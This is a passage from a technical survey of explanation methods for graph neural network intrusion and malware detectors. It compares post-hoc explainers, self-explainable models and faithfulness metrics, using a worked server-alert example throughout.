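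The penalty weights affect the result as much as the starting values do. In one experiment, He, Rafiey and colleagues used a common software library's default weights, 0.005 for size and 1 for entropy. With these, B and C both rise and the mask keeps all three edges. An irrelevant edge can also survive, unless the software has already discarded edges without influence. If D starts at 0.6, the entropy penalty pushes it up with a force of 0.08, while the size penalty pushes it down with a force of only 0.005.

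He, Rafiey and colleagues use a simple rule to explain much of GNNExplainer's output. If an edge's gradient has the same sign at every weight between 0 and 1, the best mask keeps the edge when the sign is positive and drops it when the sign is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a baseline that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.998 for a one-layer network and 0.85 for the four-layer network in the infection test. Under this rule, an edge that counted against the alert gets the same zero as an irrelevant one. An analyst who wants the evidence against the alert can run GNNExplainer again with "benign" as the target label. In their two-class test, this recovered the negative evidence.

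Their analysis treats edges one at a time, which is inadequate in the server example. With all weights at 1, edges B and C have zero gradient, so the baseline would keep only edge A, which is not sufficient. GNNExplainer keeps either a sufficient pair or all three edges.

Besides gradients, GNNExplainer needs a model that accepts fractional edge weights. Vu and Thai (2020) observed in *PGM-Explainer* that most GNN libraries at the time did not support these. GNNExplainer also starts from scratch for every alert, and each round of training requires a forward and a backward pass.

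### One trained network for all alerts

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep the objective of GNNExplainer but change how the mask comes about. Their method, PGExplainer, trains a small neural network that takes the detector's final representations of an edge's two ends and outputs a score ω for the edge. To explain the classification of a single node, the network also receives that node's representation, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another. During training, random noise ε between 0 and 1 turns the score into a weight:

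weight = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a "temperature". When τ is small, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, so training resembles drawing actual subgraphs while still allowing gradients. The explainer runs the detector on the weighted graphs and adjusts its own network, over many graphs at once, until the detector's predictions match its original ones.

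Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new alert by scoring each edge once. This reduces the computation from the order of T·|E| for GNNExplainer to |E|, where |E| is the number of edges and T is the number of training rounds. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of as much as 108 times. The comparison excludes the time to train the explainer, which a SOC would have to repeat whenever it replaced the detector. PGExplainer scores only edges. It needs gradients during training, and afterwards it still needs the detector's internal representations.

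GraphMask, introduced by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, also shares one network across many examples, but this network selects which messages to keep. For every edge in every round, it either keeps the message or replaces it with a learned constant. GraphMask uses a constant because a GNN can become unstable when a node receives far fewer messages than in training, even if the missing messages carried nothing useful. The network is trained to keep as few messages as possible while changing the detector's output by less than a set tolerance.

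Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed GraphMask to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A mask fitted to one example at a time is optimised to reproduce a known prediction, so it can settle on a small subgraph that happens to do this even if the model used much more of the graph. They tested this on a task where the edges the model needs are known. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a GNN must predict whether there are more edges of one given colour than of another, which requires counting every edge of both colours. GNNExplainer kept only correct edges but found just 16.8% of those the model used, because a single edge of the first colour is enough to reproduce "more" and an empty graph reproduces "not more". GraphMask found all the edges, with 98.8% precision. A version fitted to each example separately found 26.2%, so the improvement came from sharing one network across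 examples and not from the way of masking.

On the server, GraphMask would probably keep A, B and C. In the first round, the network that scores edge B receives only the shell, the file and the message between them, so its input does not show whether C is also present. If some alerts in the training data contain B without C and others contain C without B, the network has to keep both kinds of message. If every alert contained both, it could learn to drop one of them throughout. PGExplainer is less protected against dropping B or C, because the shell's final representation already combines information from both.

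GraphMask scores edges separately for each round of message passing. It requires access to the model's internal messages and gradients, but once trained, it needs little compute per alert. Its longer explanations suit tier 3 analysts, while GNNExplainer's shorter ones may be enough for triage.

### SubgraphX and Shapley values

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs directly. It builds a tree whose root is the whole graph. Each branch removes a node, and the search continues until the subgraph is small enough. The tree is too large to explore completely, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which at first tries branches it has rarely visited and later favours those that have led to high scores. It considers only connected subgraphs, on the view that people find scattered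 pieces hard to understand.

The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the "winnings" are the model's score and the players are parts of the graph. Let P be the set of all players. The value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs through every group of the other players. In words, the parts join the graph one after another in random order, and φ(i) is the average change when part i arrives.

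In the server example, edges D and E never affect the alert. That leaves A, B and C, which can be added in six orders. Edge A triggers the alert when B or C is already present, which happens in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. Edge B triggers it only in the order A, B, C, and edge C only in the order A, C, B, so each has a value of 1/6. The values add up to 1, the full alert, and unlike single deletions they give B and C some credit. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient as all the weights rise together from 0 to 1, gives the same three values for the smooth version of the example. The plain gradient gives B and C zero because it is measured only at the end of that path, where all the weights are 1.

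SubgraphX treats a candidate subgraph as one player instead of adding up the values of its parts. A with B therefore scores 1, because that pair sets off the alert whatever else is present. A with C also scores 1, as do all three edges together. The size limit rules out the set of three, and chance or the order of the search decides between the two pairs. The output therefore omits the Shapley values that distinguish the three edges.

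The choice of players also changes the numbers. SubgraphX removes nodes, and if removing a node also removes its edges, the web server and the shell each receive 5/12, while the password file and the outside address each receive 1/12. The shell receives as much as the web server because every relevant edge touches it. Yuan and colleagues cite a theorem that the Shapley value is the only division to satisfy four reasonable conditions, and they conclude that this guarantees correct and fair explanations. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the players, and it does not determine whether they should be nodes, edges or groups.

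SubgraphX needs no gradients because it only runs the detector on parts of a graph, but it does so very often. The formula sums over every possible group, so to limit the number of runs, the method considers only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the candidate and samples groups at random. Even so, a search with 20 passes through the tree, ten removals per pass, ten options per removal and 100 samples per option would need 400,000 runs of the detector for one alert, unless it stored and reused earlier results. That might be acceptable for an incident under investigation, but not for every alert in a queue.

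### PGM-Explainer and conditional probabilities

Vu and Thai's PGM-Explainer can express that the shell did at least one of two things. The explainers described so far cannot, because they return a subgraph or a list of scores. PGM-Explainer picks random nodes, replaces their attributes with average values and runs the detector. It repeats this many times, recording which nodes it altered and whether the prediction changed significantly. It then discards the nodes with no statistical link to the outcome. To the remaining nodes it fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities showing how each variable depends on others.

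Suppose altering a node on the server disables its edges. If the web server and the shell are left unaltered, the alert always stops when both the password file and the outside address are altered, and never when only one of them is. A Bayesian network can represent these outcomes exactly in a table, which expresses the "or" in the rule.

PGM-Explainer ranks nodes, not edges. It needs only repeated queries, so a customer could in principle use it on a vendor's detector if the vendor allows altered inputs. It needs one run of the detector per sample, plus a number of statistical tests that can grow with the square of the number of nodes. To limit the number of tests, the method tests nodes in pairs. If a detector responded only when exactly one of two events had happened, and the method altered each event's node half of the time, neither node would show a link with the outcome by itself, and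 the method could drop both. Vu and Thai's guarantee assumes that such cases do not occur. The output also takes longer to read than a highlighted subgraph, which matters in triage.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explainer looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) considers only edge deletions. It uses a perturbation matrix with an entry for each edge that determines whether the edge is kept, and adjusts these entries by gradient descent until the prediction changes, while keeping the number of deletions small. On three standard test datasets, it found a counterfactual for most cases and removed fewer than three edges on average.

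For the server, a method that looks for the smallest change should delete A, since no other single deletion stops the alert. Deleting B and C together is also a counterfactual, and both deletions are needed, but the method will skip this pair because it is a larger change.

CF-GNNExplainer returns edges, needs gradients and runs a new search for every alert. According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), RCExplainer instead learns the detector's decision boundaries from many graphs and looks for edges whose removal moves the graph across a boundary.

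Methods that only delete cannot explain every decision. If a web server starts a shell that does nothing else, the example detector raises no alert, and no deletion will change that. Explaining why the detector missed an attack requires finding which edge, if added, would have triggered an alert. Several recent explainers can also add edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) borrows techniques from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model, and argues that additions cover cases where deletions fail.

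Edge additions are harder to keep realistic. A graph of n nodes has up to n² places for a new edge, and many of these edges would make no sense in an audit log, such as one showing a file starting a process. C2Explainer limits additions to a larger graph the user defines in advance, which *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) counts as a restriction. This may be an advantage for security data, because the SOC could list the events possible on its systems.

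Khan and colleagues describe another group of methods, such as CF², that look for subgraphs that are both sufficient and necessary: the subgraph alone gives the same prediction, and removing it changes the prediction. A subgraph can pass both tests even if removing one of its parts would not change the prediction. Suppose an alert fires when A is present with either B or C. If all three are present, A and B together pass both tests, because the pair alone sets off the alert and removing the pair takes away A. But removing only B changes nothing, because A and C still set off the alert.

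### Why explainers disagree about one alert

On the server, correct methods give five different answers:

| Question | Answer | Methods that ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Which small subgraph is enough for the alert? | A with B, or A with C | GNNExplainer, SubgraphX |
| What is the smallest deletion that stops the alert? | A | CF-GNNExplainer |
| What happens when one edge goes and all others stay? | Only A matters | Occlusion, plain gradients |
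| How much does each edge contribute on average? | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | Shapley values over edges, integrated gradients |
| Which messages does the detector use across many alerts? | Probably A, B and C | GraphMask |

These answers don't contradict each other. If one explainer returns A and another returns A with C, the analyst has no reason to conclude that either is broken. A majority vote among explainers would mainly count how many of them address the same question. It makes sense to compare methods within a row of the table, but the choice between rows depends on what the analyst wants to do, such as test whether a rule is too broad or find the one event without which nobody would have looked at the server.

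Some disagreements between explainers are more serious. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers on graphs whose relevant part is known, scoring each from 0 to 100 by how well its edges matched that part. On a dataset of molecules labelled for benzene rings, PGExplainer scored 65, plain gradients 47 and GNNExplainer 26, below the 31 for randomly chosen edges. On one labelled for alkanes, the order changed, with GNNExplainer at 32, PGExplainer at 26 and plain gradients at 0. The scores assume that the model used the part people consider relevant, which is not certain. Even so, a ranking that changes from one chemical group to another is a poor basis for choosing an explainer for intrusion detection.

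The same paper identifies a source of error in most mask methods. Multiplying messages by weights below 1 removes information, but it also makes the messages smaller, and a GNN can react to the size alone. If every message in a layer has a weight of ½, the average squared size of the messages drops to a quarter, and the effect accumulates from layer to layer. A detector that adds up contributions from all nodes might then lower its score when the harmless log entry D disappears, only because the total has shrunk, and the explainer would treat D as important. The shift appeared even when the researchers masked everything except the correct explanation, so choosing better edges does not fix it. The paper proposes replacing part of each message with random noise of the same size. GraphMask's learned constant, introduced six years earlier, addresses a related problem.

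### Random starts and retrained detectors

The worked example for GNNExplainer returned a different subgraph when the starting weights changed. Since the detector was the same in both runs, the variation came from the explainer. One remedy is to run the explainer with several sets of starting weights and compare the results. Edges that appear every time, here A, are candidates for being necessary, and the edges that appear at least once show how many routes lead to the alert. This multiplies the computation, and ten identical results do not rule out another route. Explainers that share one network can be more stable, though not perfectly so. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask five times with different random seeds on each of three GNN-based systems, one that answers questions from documents and two that label who did what in a sentence. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.65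 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Changing the detector itself can change the explanation. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GNNs to tell apart two kinds of random graph that differ mainly in how many links their nodes have. Each node had four attributes: its number of links, the average number of links among its neighbours, the density of links among its neighbours, and a measure of how deep it sits in the network's core. Every model classified perfectly, but GNNExplainer's ranking of the attributes changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed, and the number of links often did not rank first.

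The researchers conclude that GNNExplainer's importance scores call for caution. Their results support caution about drawing general conclusions about the data from one model's explanation. The results do not show that the explanations were wrong, because the seed that varied was the GNN's, and the researchers retrained the GNN each time. Several of the four attributes carry overlapping information, so two models with perfect accuracy may well rely on different ones. If they do, a faithful explainer should produce different explanations for them.

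When a SOC retrains its detector every month, the same activity may set off the same alert but get a different explanation, either because the detector has changed or because the explainer starts from a random state. Analysts can tell which by running the explainer several times on both the old and new models. If the explanations vary as much within each model as between the two, the random start is enough to account for the change. If they are stable within each model but differ between the two, the detector has probably begun to rely on something else, and a tier 3 analyst should find out what.

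## How graph models are built to explain themselves

A self-explainable GNN computes f(G) = g(e(G)), where the extractor e selects part of the graph G and the classifier g makes a prediction from that part. Designers train e and g together. A post-hoc explainer instead tests fragments of graphs on a detector that was trained only on whole graphs. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) argues that the detector may misjudge those fragments.

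The researchers compared built-in and post-hoc methods on Mutag, a set of molecules in which the groups of atoms that cause mutations are known. PGExplainer and GraphMask picked out the right groups early in training, but after about ten rounds their explanations became much worse, even as training loss fell. The researchers scored each method by the chance, in percent, that it ranks a relevant edge above an irrelevant one. These two explainers and GNNExplainer scored 61 to 62, while GSAT, the built-in model that the paper introduces, scored 99.6. On artificial graphs with a strong misleading pattern, GSAT lost its lead, scoring 72.0 against 72.3 for PGExplainer. As in the benzene and alkane tests, these scores measure whether an explanation agrees with known chemistry (its plausibility), not whether the detector relied on that chemistry.

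### How an extractor learns what to keep

GSAT (graph stochastic attention) is a typical design. A GNN computes a representation of every node in the full graph. A small network then gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, based on the representations of the two nodes it connects. The same GNN runs again on the graph selected by these scores, and a final layer turns the result into a prediction. Some other models keep only the edges that score above a threshold, or a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges.

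Training has to balance two aims, which Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, write as

max I(G_S; Y) − β · R(G_S)

I(G_S; Y) is the mutual information between the subgraph and the label, R is a penalty that keeps the subgraph concise, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Y is the true label here because the model is still being trained, whereas in GNNExplainer's objective it was the prediction of a finished model. In practice, training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus the penalty. Without the penalty, the extractor could pass on all five edges of the example server without raising the loss.

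### Four ways to limit the subgraph

The simplest penalty is on size. SMGNN, a model that Azzolin and colleagues introduced in their 2025 analysis of self-explainable GNNs, adds

β · (sum of all edge scores) / |E|

together with an entropy term like the one in GNNExplainer. On the server, keeping all five edges costs β and keeping only A and B costs 0.4β. Either choice is enough to predict the alert, so training favours the pair and drops C along with the two irrelevant edges.

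GSAT limits information instead of size. During training it keeps each edge at random, with probability p, and adds for each edge the penalty

p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The penalty is a divergence, which measures how far an edge's probability p of being kept lies from a preset probability r (the "Bernoulli prior"). With the default r = 0.7, the penalty is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0, so it is larger for deleting an edge for certain than for keeping it for certain. An irrelevant edge tends to end up near 0.7, so an analyst who took 0.7 to mean "fairly important" would misread the output. Miao and colleagues recommend ranking the edges and showing only the top ones.

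The random deletions are meant to make the model raise p for every edge it needs, but they work less well when one edge can replace another. If A has p = 1 and B and C both stay at 0.7, at least one of B and C survives in 91% of the random draws. If β is large enough, the penalty for raising p for B or C outweighs the benefit of avoiding the 9% of draws that delete both. The explanation then consists of A alone, and B and C rank the same as the login service's log entry.

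Miao and colleagues prove that their ideal objective recovers the pattern that determines the label and ignores misleading correlations. The proof assumes that, apart from random noise, the pattern can be identified from the label. Security data will rarely satisfy this assumption. On the server, A with B and A with C both mean "attack", so the pair cannot be identified from the label and the guarantee does not apply.

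CAL, short for causal attention learning, tries to stop a detector from using such correlations. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, split each graph into a "causal" part and a "trivial" part, and minimise

L = L_sup + λ₁ · L_unif + λ₂ · L_caus

L_sup is the classification loss on the causal part. L_unif pushes the prediction from the trivial part towards equal probabilities for all labels. L_caus is the loss for the causal intervention, in which the model adds the numerical representation of one graph's causal part to that of another, randomly chosen graph's trivial part and is trained to predict the first graph's label from the sum. The model combines representations because joining pieces of the graphs themselves could produce an impossible graph.

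Suppose the scheduler's temporary file, edge E, accompanies 90% of the attacks in the training data. An ordinary detector does better on that data by using E. In CAL, once E is in the trivial part, the random exchange breaks E's link with the label, so using E no longer helps the classifier. In an artificial test with a bias of this strength, CAL raised the accuracy of GIN, a widely used GNN, from 89.6% to 95.3%. But no term in the loss ensures that E ends up in the trivial part. If E accompanied every attack, an extractor could label E causal and still achieve a low loss, because a separate classifier for the trivial part can satisfy L_unif by ignoring its input. "Causal" therefore describes what the designers hope the extractor will find, and an analyst should not treat it as a finding about an incident.

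DIR, described in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), also swaps the remainder of one graph for that of another, but it limits the subgraph to a fixed share of the edges. It ranks the edges and keeps the top K = r · |E|, where the designer sets the share r in advance, for example at 40%. The loss is the average error over the swaps plus λ times the variance of the error across them, which penalises a subgraph that predicts well with some remainders and badly with others.

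On the server, 40% of the five edges is two, exactly enough for A and B. In a graph of 1,000 edges, the same share is 400, and the analyst has to find the attack among them. A smaller share can leave too few edges in a small graph. A fixed share therefore suits provenance graphs poorly, since they vary widely in size. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) found that a badly chosen share can also lead to degenerate explanations.

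### What a subgraph cannot express

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) analysed what the penalties in SMGNN and GSAT lead to if training succeeds completely. They assume perfect accuracy and an extractor that either keeps an edge or drops it. The loss is then lowest exactly when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the full graph. The published version calls this a minimal explanation. In the server example, this is either A with B or A with C.

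Minimal explanations work well for rules that check whether a certain pattern exists somewhere in the graph. If edges A and B together are enough to trigger an alert, but neither is enough alone, the alert remains no matter what other edges are added. In logic, an explanation that is sufficient and has no superfluous parts is a prime implicant explanation. Many attack descriptions take this form, such as "a web server started a shell that read the password file". A minimal explanation can still be incomplete. If two unrelated attacks are under way and either would trigger the alert, the smallest subgraph shows only one of them, and the alert will remain after an analyst deals with that one.

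Rules about every node cause more trouble. In an invented example, two monitors watch a network in which machines send each other backups. One reports "healthy" if at least one backup connection exists, the other only if every machine has one. For a healthy network, the smallest subgraph that produces the same report is a single connection in both cases, so the explanation cannot show which rule is in force. If one machine has no connection and the stricter monitor reports a fault, the explanation may name a machine that works perfectly instead of the unconnected one an analyst would expect to see. This is because any machine taken alone has no connection and produces the same report. Azzolin and colleagues prove the general point with the same pair of rules.

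Subgraphs also explain rules about counts poorly. Suppose a detector raises an alert when failed logins are at least as numerous as successful ones, and a graph contains 60 failed and 40 successful logins. The smallest non-empty subgraph that triggers the alert is one failed login. This explains little, because a single failed login is ordinary and the subgraph leaves out the comparison with successful logins. A prime implicant explanation must still trigger the alert whichever of the graph's other logins are added, so it needs 40 failed logins to match the 40 successful ones. Any 40 of the 60 will do, which gives about four quadrillion equally good explanations. None of them states the rule, which fits in one short sentence.

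A better extractor would therefore not help here. Prime implicant explanations can also get larger as the graph grows, and checking one may require running the model on a very large number of subgraphs. Such rules have to be explained in another form.

### Rules, curves, trees and prototypes

Azzolin and colleagues propose dual-channel GNNs, which run a subgraph extractor alongside a readable rule:

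f(G) = aggr(g₁(G), g₂(G))

Here g₁ is a self-explainable GNN and g₂ is a simple linear model whose only input is the sum of the nodes' attributes. A small network, aggr, learns how much to rely on each. In the login example, each login would be a node marked as failed or successful, the sum would contain the number of failed and successful logins, and g₂ could compare the two.

In one test, the model had to classify graphs by whether they had at least as many red nodes as blue ones. It relied on the rule channel, whose weights could be read as "red ≥ blue". Switching off that channel cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, while switching off the subgraph channel made almost no difference. In a second test, the model had to detect whether a graph contained both a cycle and at least two red nodes. It used both channels, and switching off either one cut accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

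The readable rule also helped with larger graphs. When the graphs in the second task grew from at most 80 nodes to 250, SMGNN alone scored 55% and the dual-channel version 93%. But in a task about shapes, with unfamiliar surroundings, the dual-channel version scored 43% against 62% for SMGNN alone. On a real dataset of chemical compounds, another experiment confirmed that a rule about the number of nodes was enough for a perfect score. A security team would want to know if the same were true of a malware dataset in which the harmful programs happened to be larger. A sum of attributes cannot show which node did what, so the subgraph channel is still needed to recognise that the web server started the same shell that read the password file.

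Two other designs do not use subgraphs. The graph neural additive network (GNAN), which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a separate function for each attribute, and a reader can plot each function as a curve to see how the attribute's value raises or lowers the score. Additive scores can express an "or", which a list of edges cannot. Suppose an alert requires event A and either B or C on the server, and the attributes record whether each event has happened. A model that gives 2 points for A and 1 each for B and C, with an alert at 3 points, reproduces this rule exactly. An analyst can see from the points that A is required and that B and C are interchangeable.

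Purely additive models also have limits, however. Whatever points they assign to events, they cannot express a rule that raises an alert for A with B or for D with E, but not for A with D or B with E. The first two pairs must each reach the threshold, so the four events together score at least twice the threshold. Since the same four events make up the other two pairs, at least one of those must also reach the threshold and cause a false alert.

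A decision tree can make one test depend on the result of another. Müller and colleagues (2023) built such a model for graphs by distilling a GNN into a tree. As with any surrogate, the tree's explanations are built-in only if it replaces the GNN.

*ProtGNN* (2021) explains a prediction by comparing the graph with learned examples, called prototypes. An encoder turns the whole graph into a list of numbers. For each class, the model learns a fixed number of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The final layer predicts the class using only the similarity scores between the graph's list and each prototype. An analyst could learn that the model classified a program as malicious because the program most resembles the third malicious prototype. An extended version, ProtGNN+, also finds the subgraphs of the program most similar to each prototype.

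The explanation is built-in because the prediction is computed from the similarity scores. But it doesn't show why the encoder treats two programs as similar, as in Rudin's example of bird photographs. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the most important prototypes to see whether predictions for the class changed, and concluded that ProtGNN's prototypes do not faithfully describe a class in general. They also criticise the amount of computation ProtGNN needs to search for matching subgraphs, and report that their own model, GraphOracle, which collects subgraphs by random walks, trains up to 12.76 times faster.

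GraphOracle explains a class by the weights in its last layer, with one weight for each subgraph. These weights can be read directly if there is only one layer. If there are several, the earlier layers mix the subgraphs, so a weight in the last layer no longer corresponds to a single subgraph.

### Malware prototypes and a water-treatment plant

Prototypes appeal to malware analysts, who already think in terms of known families and techniques. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, match parts of a suspicious program with a library of known patterns. They used the control-flow graphs of 115 malicious and 320 harmless programs, training GNNs on four-fifths of the data and testing them on the rest. For the training programs that the GNN classified correctly, an explainer found the most important edges, and a search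 joined these into connected subgraphs. A subgraph went into the library if the GNN gave it the same label as the whole program.

When the GNN classifies a program as malicious, the method searches the program's graph for every pattern in the library. A node gains a point for each malicious pattern it belongs to and loses one for each harmless pattern, but a node that matches both kinds keeps only its malicious points. With exact matching, the method found at least one known pattern in 16 of the 23 malicious test programs for one type of GNN, in 15 for another and in 12 for a third. It matched none of the programs with a harmless pattern.

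This method is post-hoc, even though it uses prototypes, because the GNN makes its decision before the matching begins. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes the matching as an addition to standard explainers. If a SOC made the method built-in by allowing an alert only when a pattern matched, the detector would miss at least 7 of the 23 malicious programs.

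The library's "verified" subgraphs also warrant less confidence than the name suggests, because the GNN itself verified them. A pattern that the GNN misclassifies as malicious therefore passes the check. An analyst would need to review the patterns before treating a match as evidence of known harmful behaviour. The test covers only malicious programs, so it does not show how often the same patterns occur in harmless ones. The paper's accuracy figures of 92% to 93% are for the training data, and labelling every program harmless would be correct for 74% of the collection.

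The industrial detector by Koistinen and colleagues produces its explanation as it predicts. They tested it on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days that included 41 attacks. The nodes are 51 sensors and actuators. For each node, the network combines recent values with information from the six nodes with the highest attention weights to reconstruct the measured values. The anomaly score is the average reconstruction error.

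An analyst can therefore list the devices with the largest errors and know exactly how much each contributed to the score. The attention weights also indicate which other devices influenced each reconstruction, though they have the general weaknesses of attention as an explanation. In one attack on a pressure sensor, the alarm came from a flow meter several stages away, and the attention graph linked the two devices, which matched a known dependency in the plant.

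With a threshold that kept false alarms to about 0.1%, the detector caught 20 of the 41 attacks. In 15 of these it identified the attacked device or one directly affected, and in 12 the attention graph at least partly matched how the plant works. A version that used network traffic, including message contents, caught 22 attacks, located 15 correctly, and gave correct or partly correct links for 14. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts on the plant, made these judgments from documentation. Even a correct match would show only that the explanation is plausible.

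The explanations were perhaps most useful for finding faults in the detector. A version limited to summaries of network connections appeared to catch nine attacks, but its alarms pointed to the wrong controllers and its attention graphs contained no meaningful links, so the researchers concluded that it had caught them by chance. The 2015 sensor model raised three to four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. These alarms kept pointing to the same few sensors, which suggested that the sensors' normal readings had shifted.

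Some attention links merely joined pumps that behave alike. Giving the model a rough map of the plant removed those links, but the researchers warn that relying too heavily on such a map can hide real dependencies between distant stages.

### What built-in explanation costs in accuracy

Measuring how a built-in explanation affects detection requires training the same detector with and without it and testing both on the same data. Neither of the two security papers does this. Koistinen and colleagues compare their model with other detectors and with a simpler version of itself that still uses attention between devices. The simpler version caught 11 attacks and the full model caught 15 when both used the threshold with the best F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms). This result supports including the extra component but does not isolate the explanation's effect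 on detection.

Direct comparisons exist for molecules, sentences and images of handwritten digits converted into graphs. The plain model in each comparison below is GIN.

| Built-in model | Data | Plain GIN, % correct | With explanation, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | Digits | 95.7 | 96.2 | Miao and colleagues |
| GSAT | Sentences | 82.7 | 83.0 | Miao and colleagues |
| GSAT | Sentences | 88 | 86 | Azzolin and colleagues |
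| GSAT | Molecules (Mutag) | 81 | 79 | Azzolin and colleagues |
| SMGNN | Molecules (Mutag) | 81 | 79 | Azzolin and colleagues |
| CAL | Molecules (NCI1) | 82.7 | 83.9 | Sui and colleagues |
| DIR | Digits | 95.7 | 88.5 | Miao and colleagues |

Most differences are two points or less in either direction, and many are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. ProtGNN fits the same pattern. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, a 2022 paper that proposes a competing model, reports 86.5% for ProtGNN on sentences, compared with 87.3% for GIN. The favourable results for GSAT and CAL come from the researchers who designed them. For GSAT on sentences, the designers found a small gain and Azzolin and colleagues found a small loss, so the safest conclusion is that any loss on these data is close to zero. That supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models can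 match black boxes, at least for the partial interpretability that an extractor provides.

DIR is the exception. It lost seven points on the digits in the comparison by Miao and colleagues. In the 2026 study by Azzolin and colleagues, it reached only 42% on a digits dataset, and its results varied greatly between runs.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how short the explanation has to be. Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN with increasingly heavy penalties on explanation size, using artificial graphs that each contain one of two shapes. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% when the penalty weight β was small, then fell to 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. A SOC that wants explanations of three edges instead of thirty may therefore miss more attacks, and it can measure how many more by training the detector at several values of β.

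If the SOC already has a trained GNN and access to its weights, it can save work by starting GSAT from that network and continuing the training with random deletions and the information penalty. Miao and colleagues report that this almost never reduced accuracy and often improved the explanations. But the result is a new detector, so the SOC has to check that it still catches the attacks the old one caught.

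Accuracy is the wrong measure for that check because attacks are so rare. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to attacks. If its false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, but analysts receive about 100 more false alerts a day. If it misses five more of the attack events, its accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points. A difference in accuracy that looks negligible in the table could therefore mean that a detector has become unusable or has lost half its detections. A SOC should tune both versions to produce the same number of false alerts a day and compare how many attacks each one finds.

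## Whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can look right to an expert and still misdescribe the detector. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what an expert expects, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Suppose a detector raises an alert on the example server whenever the scheduler writes a temporary file (edge E). Most analysts would believe an explanation that points to the web server's shell and the password file (A and B), even though it would be false. The correct explanation is the temporary file, which would look absurd to them.

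Azzolin and colleagues built a case of this kind for their 2026 paper on degenerate explanations. They took images of handwritten digits converted into graphs and coloured two corner patches of each image, using a different colour for each digit. They then trained two self-explainable GNNs, GSAT and SMGNN, to classify the images and to present only the digit and its immediate surroundings as the explanation. Both models reached almost 100% accuracy, and their explanations scored 99 out of 100 for matching the intended ones. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. When they blacked out the digit and left the colours alone, accuracy fell to about 9%, roughly the same as guessing. The models needed both the digit and the colours, but the explanations showed only the digit.

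Many evaluations of explainers measure plausibility alone, including the comparison on molecules in which GSAT scored 99.6.

### Sufficiency and necessity scores

Nobody can read off from a GNN's weights what it used, so researchers test faithfulness by altering the graph and running the model again. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the two most common scores. With f for the model's predicted label, G for the full graph and R for the explanatory subgraph, Tai and colleagues write them in essence as follows:

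Fid⁻ = 0 if f(R) = f(G), otherwise 1

Fid⁺ = 0 if f(G without R) = f(G), otherwise 1

Fid⁻ measures sufficiency. Its best value is 0, when the model makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone as from the full graph. Fid⁺ measures necessity, and its best value is 1, when removing the subgraph changes the prediction. Researchers average both scores over many graphs. A finer version records how much the predicted probability changes, even if the label stays the same. Dhanuka and Rastogi use it for GNNExplainer's explanations of KAIROS, the intrusion detector for provenance graphs. Removing the explanatory subgraph lowered the model's probability by 0.82, while keeping only the subgraph lowered it by 0.15.

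The names of the scores are not standard. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses Fidelity⁺ for sufficiency and Fidelity⁻ for necessity, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also swaps the two formulas. Papers also differ in what they compare the model's output with. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the graph's true label instead of the model's original prediction, which works on test data but not for a new alert, because nobody yet knows its true label.

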